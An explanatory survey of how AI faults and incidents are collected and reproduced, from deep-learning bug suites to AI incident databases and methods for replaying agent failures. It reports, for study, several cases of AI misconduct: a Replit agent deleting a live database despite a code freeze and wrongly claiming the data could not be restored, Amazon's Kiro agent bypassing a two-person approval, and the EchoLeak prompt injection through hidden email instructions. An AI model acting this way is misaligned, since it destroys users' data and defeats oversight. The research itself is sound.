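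Another DeepFD fault breaks the second. A programmer was training a network to read handwritten digits and got 10% accuracy, about as good as guessing. The accepted answer pointed out a likely typo that rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. DeepFD's fix corrects the typo but also replaces the functions in the last two layers and changes how many examples the network processes at a time. One of the new functions normally suits yes-or-no questions, not a choice among ten digits. A repair tool that corrected only the typo would have done what the programmer needed, but its patch wouldn't match the suite's.

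The toxicity network in DeepLocalize violates the third criterion. The programmer had printed a list of correct answers in the post to show where the predictions went wrong. DeepLocalize split this list into eight columns and trained the network on them instead of the original file, so the inputs from which the network was supposed to predict toxicity are missing.

The example for the fourth criterion also comes from DeepFD. A programmer who wanted to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of images, posted code that instead trained a network on 10,000 rows of ones and 10,000 rows of zeros. DeepFD reproduces these data exactly, but no one would train a useful network on them.

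### From 490 faults to 47

The five suites contain 490 faults. Jahangirova and colleagues set aside 185 before applying the criteria, often because a link was dead or the code was missing. Many of the entries from TFBugs2018 were only requests for advice. In seven Defects4ML entries the faulty and fixed programs were identical, or differed only in variable names and printed messages. Two of the researchers judged the suites independently and then settled their disagreements. The table shows how many of the eligible faults met each criterion:

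| Suite | Faults | Eligible | Faulty code matches | Fix matches | Data match | Data realistic | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 151 | 21 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 4 (19.0%) |
| DeepLocalize | 41 | 38 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 29 | 11 (28.9%) |
| DeepFD | 52 | 36 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 22 | 2 (5.6%) |
| Defects4ML | 100 | 68 | 58 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 29 (42.6%) |
| SFData | 146 | 142 | 50 | 114 | 102 | 23 | 1 (0.7%) |
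| All | 490 | 305 | 161 | 222 | 219 | 130 | 47 (15.4%) |

(The paper's text gives 23 and 21 matches for DeepFD instead of 14 and 14. Those are DeepLocalize's figures, and only the ones in the table add up to the totals.)

Some of the mismatches undermine the comparison between the two versions. DeepLocalize sometimes shortened the training or used less data in the faulty version, and either change can lower accuracy by itself. For some faults in DeepFD, the faulty version has 20% less training data than the original program, and the fixed version restores it. If the fixed version then scores higher, either the repair or the extra data could be the reason. Isolating the fix, as Defects4J does, avoids this problem.

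DeepFD took 34 of its 52 faults from the same posts and commits as DeepLocalize, but the files in the two suites differ, so the two groups built different "real" faults from the same reports.

Researchers built four of the five suites to evaluate their own work. Jahangirova and colleagues warn that this could lead them to unintentionally favour faults and fixes that suit their own tools. Defects4ML, the only suite created for general use, had the largest share of faults that met all four criteria. With only five suites, that could be a coincidence, but makers with no tool to promote have less reason to adjust a fault.

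### Twenty runs of each version

The researchers then tried to reproduce 90 faults: the 47 that met all four criteria and another 43 from SFData that met the two about code. They waived the data criteria for SFData because a shape fault depends on the grid's dimensions, not on whether its numbers are realistic.

They ran the faulty and fixed versions of each program 20 times. If the symptom was a crash, the faulty version had to crash every time and the fixed version had to finish every time. If the symptom was poor performance, the worst run of the fixed version had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one. For example, if the faulty version's accuracy ranged from 61% to 68%, a fixed version that scored between 70% and 77% would pass, but a single run at 67% would make it fail. The difference between the versions also had to be statistically significant and more than negligible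 in size.

Under this rule, a fix with no effect would pass by luck about once in 138 billion attempts, because all 20 of its scores would have to be higher than all 20 from the faulty runs. But the rule can also reject a fix that helps. Suppose accuracy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 faulty runs will typically be nearly 4 points above their average, and the worst of 20 fixed runs nearly 4 points below theirs. The fix would have to raise average accuracy by about 7 points to have an even chance of passing, and many useful improvements are smaller than that.

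| Suite | Tried | Stopped by version problems | Reproduced | Stable over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| DeepLocalize | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepFD | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 29 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| SFData | 44 | 11 | 29 | 29 |
| All | 90 | 19 | 49 | 46 |

SFData raises the overall success rate to 54%, because its failures are crashes and need no judgement about accuracy. In the other four suites, the researchers reproduced 20 of 46 faults (43%), and 17 of the 20 were stable. Those four suites started with 344 faults, so about 5% turned out to be faithful, realistic and stable.

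The 19 version problems are the same kind of decay that broke the Java suites, and they don't show whether a fault was real when it was collected. Excluding them, the success rate would be 69%. The other failures in Defects4ML are harder to excuse. Four programs stopped with errors, two got worse after the repair, and in nine the repair made no statistically significant difference. Those nine would still have failed under a more lenient rule about overlapping scores.

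### Why a Java bug is easier to copy

The missing `f` in Math-70 is a fault whatever numbers the solver works on. But a network gets much of its behaviour from its training data, so changing the data can remove a fault or create a new one. The weights also usually start at random values, and the program usually shuffles the examples, so two runs of the same code produce slightly different networks. Reproducing a deep-learning fault therefore requires the data as well as the right code and libraries, which are enough for a Java bug. It also requires enough runs to tell the fault from bad luck.

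Deep-learning faults are also less well recorded. Java developers usually commit their work as they go, so the faulty version stays in the project's history. People who build neural networks often commit their code only after training a model that performs well, so their earlier mistakes leave no trace. This is why 84% of the eligible faults came from Stack Overflow and only 16% from GitHub.

A forum post may describe the problem only as low accuracy or slow training, and the answer may be a list of things to try. Jahangirova and colleagues allowed for this when they compared fixes. They counted a fix as a match even if it applied only some of the suggestions in an answer, and if an answer recommended changing a setting without giving a value, they accepted any new value. Even so, more than a quarter of the fixes didn't match.

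Many of the fixes also bundle several changes. About 38% of the faults involve more than one change, the average in DeepFD is 3.2, and one fault in Defects4ML involves 13. If a network improves after four simultaneous changes, one of them may account for the whole improvement. The Defects4J maintainers trim fixes by hand, but this is much harder when each check requires training a network many times.

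Jahangirova and colleagues suspect that some suite makers used a post as inspiration and then altered the program until roughly the right symptom appeared, which they compare to making mutants by hand. If so, those suites offer little that openly planted faults would not, since DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults in Keras programs, can already imitate 43% of the faults in DeepLocalize, DeepFD and Defects4ML.

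### Are the criteria too strict?

If a programmer posts toy data, no copy of the post can meet both data criteria. An exact copy fails the fourth criterion, and replacing the toy data with MNIST fails the third. Such a post can still record a genuine mistake by a real programmer, which is all that "real" means in Defects4J.

How much this matters depends on the fault. Any data with negative answers would expose the ReLU mistake in the toxicity network, but whether a network learns too slowly could depend on the data. In SFData, 44 faults have faithful code and a faithful fix, but only one also meets both data criteria. Without SFData, the share of faults that meet all four criteria rises from 15.4% to 28%, which is a fairer summary of the other suites.

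The researchers also defined realistic data loosely. They counted any well-known dataset, and 52 of the 90 faults with such data use MNIST. Another eight use XOR, a logical function with four possible inputs. These are student exercises and research benchmarks. A suite built on them may not show how a tool will perform on a large commercial model, even if it reproduces every fault exactly.

Jahangirova and colleagues don't insist that everyone discard the faults that fail. They offer the criteria as a checklist for people building new suites, who can explain why they departed from one, and they have published their labels so that users can select by whichever criteria matter to them. This is a better use of the criteria than the headline figure of 47 suggests. Someone testing a tool for shape faults can ignore the data labels, while someone studying accuracy should probably require all four.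 (Editors of AI incident collections could label their records in a similar way.)

Strict selection leaves researchers with very few faults to study. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues reproduced only nine of 58 faults from DeepFD. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compares localization tools on nine real faults from DeepFD and adds artificial faults from DeepCrime to enlarge the sample. With nine faults, one success or failure changes a tool's score by 11 points.

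### Bugs in the code around a language model

Some newer suites cover AI agents, programs that let a language model carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, sends prompts to the model, interprets the replies, runs the tools and keeps track of what has happened. A bug in the harness comes from a faulty line that somebody can fix, so the Defects4J method should suit harness bugs better than badly trained networks.

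Rahardja, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Agent Fix Agent Issues?*, started with 201 issues that developers had resolved and spent 500 person-hours turning 50 of them into a suite called AgentIssue-Bench. According to the preprint, *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (2025), they wrote a triggering test for each issue from its description and checked that it failed in the way the user had reported. They ran the test three times on both the buggy and fixed versions and dropped any issue with inconsistent results.

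Most of the issues they couldn't reproduce had one of three causes: the model gave different answers on different runs, an outside tool or service had changed since the report, or the report left out necessary details. The last two are familiar from work on Java bugs, but varying model answers are not, and three runs are a weak test for them.

Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBug-Smith*, automated the work with language models. Their system finds resolved issues in agent projects, builds a working environment for each and writes a test that triggers the bug if the developers didn't. Only 47% of the issues came with a test. On 225 issues, the system reproduced 63 (28%) with the best of three models, while the better of two tools designed for ordinary software reproduced 31. Getting the software to run was a large part of the difficulty, since even the best model built a working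 environment for only 93 of the issues. Across all three models, the system reproduced 75 bugs, and a manual check confirmed that 74 of the tests captured the reported failure. The resulting suite, Live-Harness-Bench, has 200 bugs and can grow as developers fix more.

To avoid the model's randomness, a test may replace the call to the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared reply, but it must run the actual faulty harness code. For example, if a harness crashes when the model returns an empty message, the mock returns an empty message every time, which makes the crash as repeatable as the one in Math-70.

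These tests accept many incorrect patches, a familiar weakness. When Cheng and colleagues ran a coding agent on the 200 bugs, its patches passed the tests for 19.5% of them, but the researchers judged the patches correct for only 9%, which means more than half of those that passed were wrong. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the repair rate is out of date, but the gap is still a reason for caution about the tests.

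Writing a good mock requires knowing what the model returned when the failure happened. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) recommends that users and developers collect the model's output, the instructions it sent to its tools, the state of its context and the log of its tool calls. Many existing reports are written descriptions with nothing to run. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) read 4,341 posts and code snippets about agents and labelled 1,268 bugs by type, cause and effect. Their collection is much larger than either executable suite, but it contains nothing a repair tool can run.

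A mock also limits what such a suite can contain. Live-Harness-Bench accepts an issue only if developers changed the harness to resolve it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because the harness garbled the folder's name, the suite can include the bug. If the harness worked and the model chose the wrong folder, there may be no faulty line to repair, and a mock that always returns that choice would reproduce the deletion without showing why the model made it.

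## What do AI incident collections record, and how often is the cause known?

A news article is usually enough to get an AI incident into a public collection. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines data from MIT, the OECD and AIAAIC to study how organisations respond to AI failures, and describes all of it as coming from the news media. Reporters can often find out who was harmed and which company ran the system, but they can rarely see inside it.

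### How a case gets in

Human editors apply the AI Incident Database's detailed written rules. Atherton and McGregor give the editors five questions. Did a specific event happen? Was there an identifiable AI system? Did the system help cause the harm? Was the harm real, or at least a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company gathers employee data for an AI programme and exposes it through ordinary access settings, editors exclude the event because no AI caused the leak. The Defects4J maintainers answer a similar question about a bug by running the program with and without the fix, whereas an editor has to imagine the event without the AI. The question also concerns the whole system, so answering it doesn't identify which part went wrong.

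A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own odd movement and shuts down. The rule keeps out trivial events, but it also leaves the database with few examples of built-in safeguards that worked.

The AI Incident Database's editors don't need to know the exact model, and Atherton and McGregor warn them not to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. The editors may remove a record if later reporting undermines the claim that AI played a part. The database also invites the public to submit an event when in doubt.

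At the OECD, language models do the screening. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first groups articles about the same event. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles too, and the event takes the most common label. A third model writes the title, summary and other fields from three of the articles. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate. (These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the OECD may have replaced them by now.)

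The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is broad enough to include events where no AI system failed. New entries in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* on 10 November 2026 included a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The monitor's models labelled both as hazards. They labelled another entry, about a man who had used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, as an incident.

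AIAAIC's editors choose cases by hand. Their definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers sudden public events that cause harm or could cause it. The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds its own labels. None of the four collections requires anyone to reproduce the failure.

### Sizes and contents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts the records in copies of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository downloaded on 17 June 2026. The figure for the MIT tracker comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

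| Collection | Size in 2026 | Who admits cases | What a record can hold besides a summary and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 incidents (June) | Editors | Developer, user, harmed parties and system, with optional labels for harm and cause |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November) | Language models | Country, industry, type of harm, people affected, and sometimes how independently the system acted |
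| AIAAIC Repository | 2,249 incidents and controversies (June) | Editors | System, sector, risk and harm |
| MIT tracker | 1,366 incidents (March) | The AI Incident Database's editors | Type of risk, severity, and a broad label for the cause |

These counts keep changing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database between May and July, which brought its numbering to 1618. The OECD's monitor listed 14,557 incidents and hazards in late April and has since grown by about 22 a day. The OECD's total is more than ten times that of the AI Incident Database, largely because its models select much more material, including forecasts and lobbying.

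Even the two hand-picked collections have limited overlap. Wang and her colleagues looked for incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both. The sample is small, but it suggests that neither collection comes close to listing every event that reaches the press.

A typical entry gives investigators little to work with, as one OECD record shows. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year's worth of lecture notes during a routine editing task, though the professor later recovered the files. The entry labels the harm as economic, the system's autonomy as low and its task as content generation. A model-written explanation describes the event as a malfunction. But the entry doesn't include the professor's instructions, the version of Claude or the commands it ran, so investigators can't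 tell from it whether the harness garbled a file name or the model chose the wrong file.

### Known causes and potential ones

The AI Incident Database has a scheme for labelling technical causes, called GMF for goals, methods and failures. Pittaras and McGregor describe it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI incident happened, so experts infer the likely causes from public reports. The goal is what the system was for, such as recognising faces. The method is the technology behind it, such as a particular kind of neural network. The failure is the technical reason the system went wrong.

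Each label is also marked "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly the evidence supports it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, this encourages annotators to separate what somebody observed from what is only likely. Annotators can also attach the passage from a news report that led them to a label. The goal is nearly always known and the method often is, but identifying the failure usually takes expert judgement.

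*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), for example, reproduces a record of an incident in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Two press reports support the record. An annotator could safely mark the robot's goal, handling goods in a warehouse, as known. The method is harder to identify because one of the reports refers only to an "automated machine". The robot might have failed to recognise the can as an obstacle, but the annotator could mark this cause as potential at best. Somebody might instead have left the can in the wrong place, in which case the robot may have worked as its designers intended.

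A recorded cause can also be too broad to help anyone fix the system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. Its GMF label is "distributional bias", which roughly means that the training data were skewed. They note that better information might reveal a more specific cause, such as the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. They also describe two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. A scheme with too little context could file both under the same technical cause, though an engineer would have to fix two different things.

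The MIT tracker's causal labels are broader still. They record who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it arose. For the web shop that charged €5 for free delivery, they would record that a program caused the harm by accident after its release. These labels would be accurate, but they would not help anyone find the faulty comparison.

Nobody has labelled the whole AI Incident Database, so there is no overall figure for how often the cause is known. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of its classification schemes covers every incident, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records contain only the basic fields. A percentage from the labelled records would partly reflect which records the annotators chose to label.

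Many incidents may involve no technical fault. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of 499 publicly reported incidents, attributes most of them to the way people used the systems. If a criminal clones somebody's voice to commit fraud, the cause may be known and the voice generator may have worked as designed. If so, the incident lacks the fix that Defects4J requires because there was no fault to repair, rather than because the cause is unknown.

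### What an investigator would need

Ezell and his co-authors sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups, drawing on accident investigation in aviation and other industries. One incident can involve all three. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are flaws visible in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking a file, though calling them cognitive doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

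To tell these causes apart, investigators need several kinds of information:

| Information | Examples | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, emails and web pages the model received, its written reasoning, its actions | Did a hidden instruction reach the model and change what it did? |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, recent changes, random settings, access to the model itself | Did an update introduce the problem, and does it happen again? |
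| Tool information | Permissions, error messages, the state of an account before and after | Did a tool fail, or did the agent have more access than it needed? |

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them why it worked. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These explanations might call for different repairs, and without the logs and Microsoft's documentation, an outsider can't judge whether the patch fixed the actual cause.

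Outsiders rarely get this information, partly for good reasons. Prompts can contain personal details, and developers treat much of their documentation as a trade secret. Developers also have little incentive to publish findings that make them look bad. In 2025, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, so the logs could already be gone if an incident reached the press two months later. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of this default storage.

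Even investigators with full access to the records may not find the cause. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each of which seemed beneficial, might have combined to cause it. A model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

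Some incidents have several causes, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the harm. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person approval required for such changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Narrower access, an approval step that the agent couldn't skip, or a better choice by the model might each have prevented the outage. A collection that records only one cause per incident would leave out the other two.

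### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to record more of these details from public sources. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, up to 5 September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

Kumar and colleagues required each record to have a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads without such support. They preferred first-hand sources, such as a court or the company involved, and marked 30 records based on second-hand reports as less certain. A quotation shows only that a source made a claim, and they did not confirm every detail or reproduce the failures.

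The registry has fields for the agent's role, how independently it acted, what triggered the event and which safeguards were in place. If the source doesn't provide an answer, the field is marked unknown, so an article that doesn't mention a safeguard isn't taken as evidence that there was none.

For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the public sources don't reveal how the safeguards performed. Tool access is marked unknown in all 487, although Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include this basic fact. Kumar and colleagues also flagged 113 records in which the AI's role was debatable. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked every record with those labels in view, so we don't know how often two people working independently would agree.

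The registry separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that somebody showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. That was realised harm. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration, because no source documented any harm to a customer. Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm, but the share depends heavily on how the case became public:

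| How the case surfaced | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Researcher or company disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Of the 202 records of attacks and safety failures, 179 involved realised harm, compared with five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations. The overall 38% therefore depends on the mix of records and is not a failure rate. Adding another 100 harmless demonstrations would lower it to 31% without any agent becoming safer. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of times people used these agents, which no public collection includes.

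A single source can also shift the figures. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without them, the share rises to 31%.

The same problem could easily produce a false finding that autonomy makes systems more dangerous. In those 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, but the records on assistants come mostly from disclosures and demonstrations, while those on autonomous systems include many more events from real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue to give each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least autonomous to the most. The share no longer rises steadily with autonomy, though the adjustment is rough because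 some groups contain only one or two records.

The registry is better suited to finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a benchmark for agent security, has 1,054 test cases, and in every one an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads. None resembles the registry's 92 safety failures, in which nobody attacked the agent. A test designer can use that comparison without knowing how common either kind of failure is. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products, but users can check each record against its source.

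### A collection in which every cause is known

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, took the opposite approach and included only incidents with a documented root cause. Each incident also had to have affected users or triggered an alert to on-call engineers. They collected 150 failures of systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that fetches documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports.

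With this information, Paul and Nandy could identify faults that a news article would almost certainly miss. In one company, a scheduled job changed the method for indexing documents but not the corresponding method for processing questions. The search tool kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody noticed until a user complained nine days later. About half of the 150 incidents were silent in this way, and they took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

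The cause is known in all 150 cases because the rule admits only cases with a known cause, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often engineers find one. The rule favours failures that leave clear evidence, such as mismatched formats, slow tools and outdated indexes, in organisations that keep logs and write up what they learn. If every component worked but the model made a bad choice on one run, an engineer would have less to document, and the incident would probably be less likely to qualify. The open-source cases also disproportionately involve two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company cases come from only a few organisations.

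A documented cause can also be wrong. In one incident, a program sent a threshold of 0.85 from Python to TypeScript and back. According to Paul and Nandy, a loss of precision turned it into 0.85000000000000001, a check for exact equality failed, and the system dropped 23% of its results. But the standard number format of both languages stores these as the same number, so `0.85 == 0.85000000000000001` is `True` in Python. Either something else caused the mismatch, such as comparing the numbers as text, or the explanation is mistaken. Rerunning the exchange would probably have shown which within minutes.

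## Can a reported AI incident be made to happen again?

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while building an app for Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. The project was under a code freeze, which was meant to prevent any changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), but the restoration worked.

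An investigator who wants to see this failure again could try replay or replication. Replay means rerunning the recorded session with the model's original outputs, so a faithful replay ends the same way every time. Replication means rebuilding the situation and having a model generate new outputs. One run may end in a deletion and the next in a request for permission, so the result is the rate of failure across runs.

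### Replaying a recording

Chawla and Koul (2026) describe Chronicle, a replay tool they released in September 2026. A developer marks each point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle saves the input and output at each one. In a full replay, Chronicle returns the saved output at every marked point, so no model runs. This repeats the failure at almost no cost, but it can't test a repair to one of the agent's tools, because the tools don't run either.

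Chronicle uses cut-point replay, which runs some of the marked points live and takes the rest from the record. In one example, a trading agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test takes the model's mistaken order from the record and runs the trading tool live. The test fails with the original tool and passes once a developer adds a limit on order value, much as a triggering test does for an ordinary bug.

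Chawla and Koul built six such incidents. The other five are a refund that matched the order number instead of the price, a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a live file. Each involves only three steps: a model call, a tool call and another model call. In all six, the tests failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a harmless rewording. Chawla and Koul also made 192 mutants of the repaired tools. The tests caught only 51, but none of the other 141 allowed the recorded mistake. Most of the 141 differed from the repaired tool only on inputs that the recording didn't contain.

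Chawla and Koul simulated every model call with a fixed reply, so the tests involved no real model. They also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. They found no differences across 20 full replays, which confirms that the replay mechanism works but not that it can handle a live model. Even with real recordings, cut-point replay would show whether a new safeguard stops a particular bad order, not how often a model would place one. It also works only if somebody was recording the session before it went wrong. For the Replit incident, the public has Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

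*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) combines the two methods. It repeats the recorded actions of a failed run up to a chosen step and checks that every response from the environment matches the record exactly. It then substitutes a different action and lets the same model continue by itself, five times. As a control, it does the same with the original action, because a model sometimes recovers on a second attempt without help.

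Their results also suggest how often a failure is a one-off. They gave their agents two fresh attempts at each of 124 tasks the agents had failed, and only 78 of the failures recurred at least once. These attempts took place in a simulated back office that the researchers could restore perfectly, whereas nobody outside Replit could restore Lemkin's session that way.

### How many runs are enough?

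Suppose a model does harm with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing the harm at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20%, a researcher who stops after three runs has a 51% chance of missing the harm (0.8³). If p is 1 in 1,000, the researcher needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A stricter researcher might demand the failure on all ten of ten runs. The chance of that is p¹⁰, which is tiny unless the failure is almost certain:

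| Harm rate | Chance that three runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of harm on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2 | 35% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 1% | 97% | 299 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 2,995 | Practically none |

A failure would need to occur in about 93% of runs to have an even chance of passing the ten-run rule. Yet rare failures can matter a great deal. If people start a million sessions a day with a product, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions happens about 1,000 times a day.

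The table gives each failure a single rate, but a real agent fails some tasks every time and others only occasionally. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent failed 65.6% of its attempts. If every task had that same failure rate, the agent would fail about 12% of tasks in all five of five attempts. It actually failed 47% of tasks all five times, and 85% at least once. A collection of this agent's failures would therefore be very different depending on whether a task had to fail every time or only once.

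### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally chooses each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer.

In practice, a reported AI incident often doesn't happen again. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models at temperature 0 and found that accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15% over ten runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same problem with newer models, and some of the agents they tested varied more at temperature 0 than at the usual temperature.

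Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to other users' requests. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0, while `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

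The company asked a model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, for 1,000 tokens about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In one speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

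So a provider could remove this source of variation, but an outside investigator using a hosted model can't. Some investigators can no longer even request temperature 0, because the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts the setting, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

Small differences between runs can also grow larger when a model acts as an agent, because each action affects its next input. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens and then use different strategies. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent set-ups five times each on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the set-up, 18% to 46% of tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs. These figures exclude runs that failed for outside reasons,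 such as a crashed test environment.

The exact model may also be gone. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. It has now retired every Claude model it offered at the time of the Replit incident, although partners such as Amazon set their own retirement dates. Models that OpenAI has shut down are also unavailable through its standard interface. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts off researchers' access, but it preserves the models' weights and hopes to make old models available again.

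This kind of decay is harder to prevent than the missing libraries that broke the Java suites, because outsiders can't save a copy of a hosted model. Incidents involving models with downloadable weights avoid this problem.

### A report as a causal claim

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, don't try to recreate the original run. They test whether the cause that a report blames makes the harm more likely with current models. Their system, ROGUE-AI, was ready in November 2026. It treats each report as a claim with five parts:

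| Part of the claim | In the Replit replication |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search for executives in a demo app |
| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze |
| Hazard | Tests that share a database with the live site |
| Action | Running the tests |
| Harm | Loss of live records |

According to the project's documentation, the tests and the live site share a database. The tests recreate the table of executives each time they start, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its repair deletes 1,206 live records.

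The researchers also build a matched control, a copy of the replication in which the tests use a temporary database. The agent has the same task, the same code freeze and the same reason to run the tests. The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = P(harm, with the hazard put in) − P(harm, with the hazard taken out)

In the original formula, "do" marks both conditions as set by the experimenter, not just observed. This matters because companies whose tests share a live database probably differ from other companies in many ways, such as how carefully they supervise agents, whereas the two copies differ only in the database.

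The researchers estimate the two probabilities with harm rates, the share of finished runs in each condition that end in harm. In the Replit replication, current models destroyed the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. The estimate of τ is therefore about 50 percentage points, which strongly supports the claim that the shared database was dangerous.

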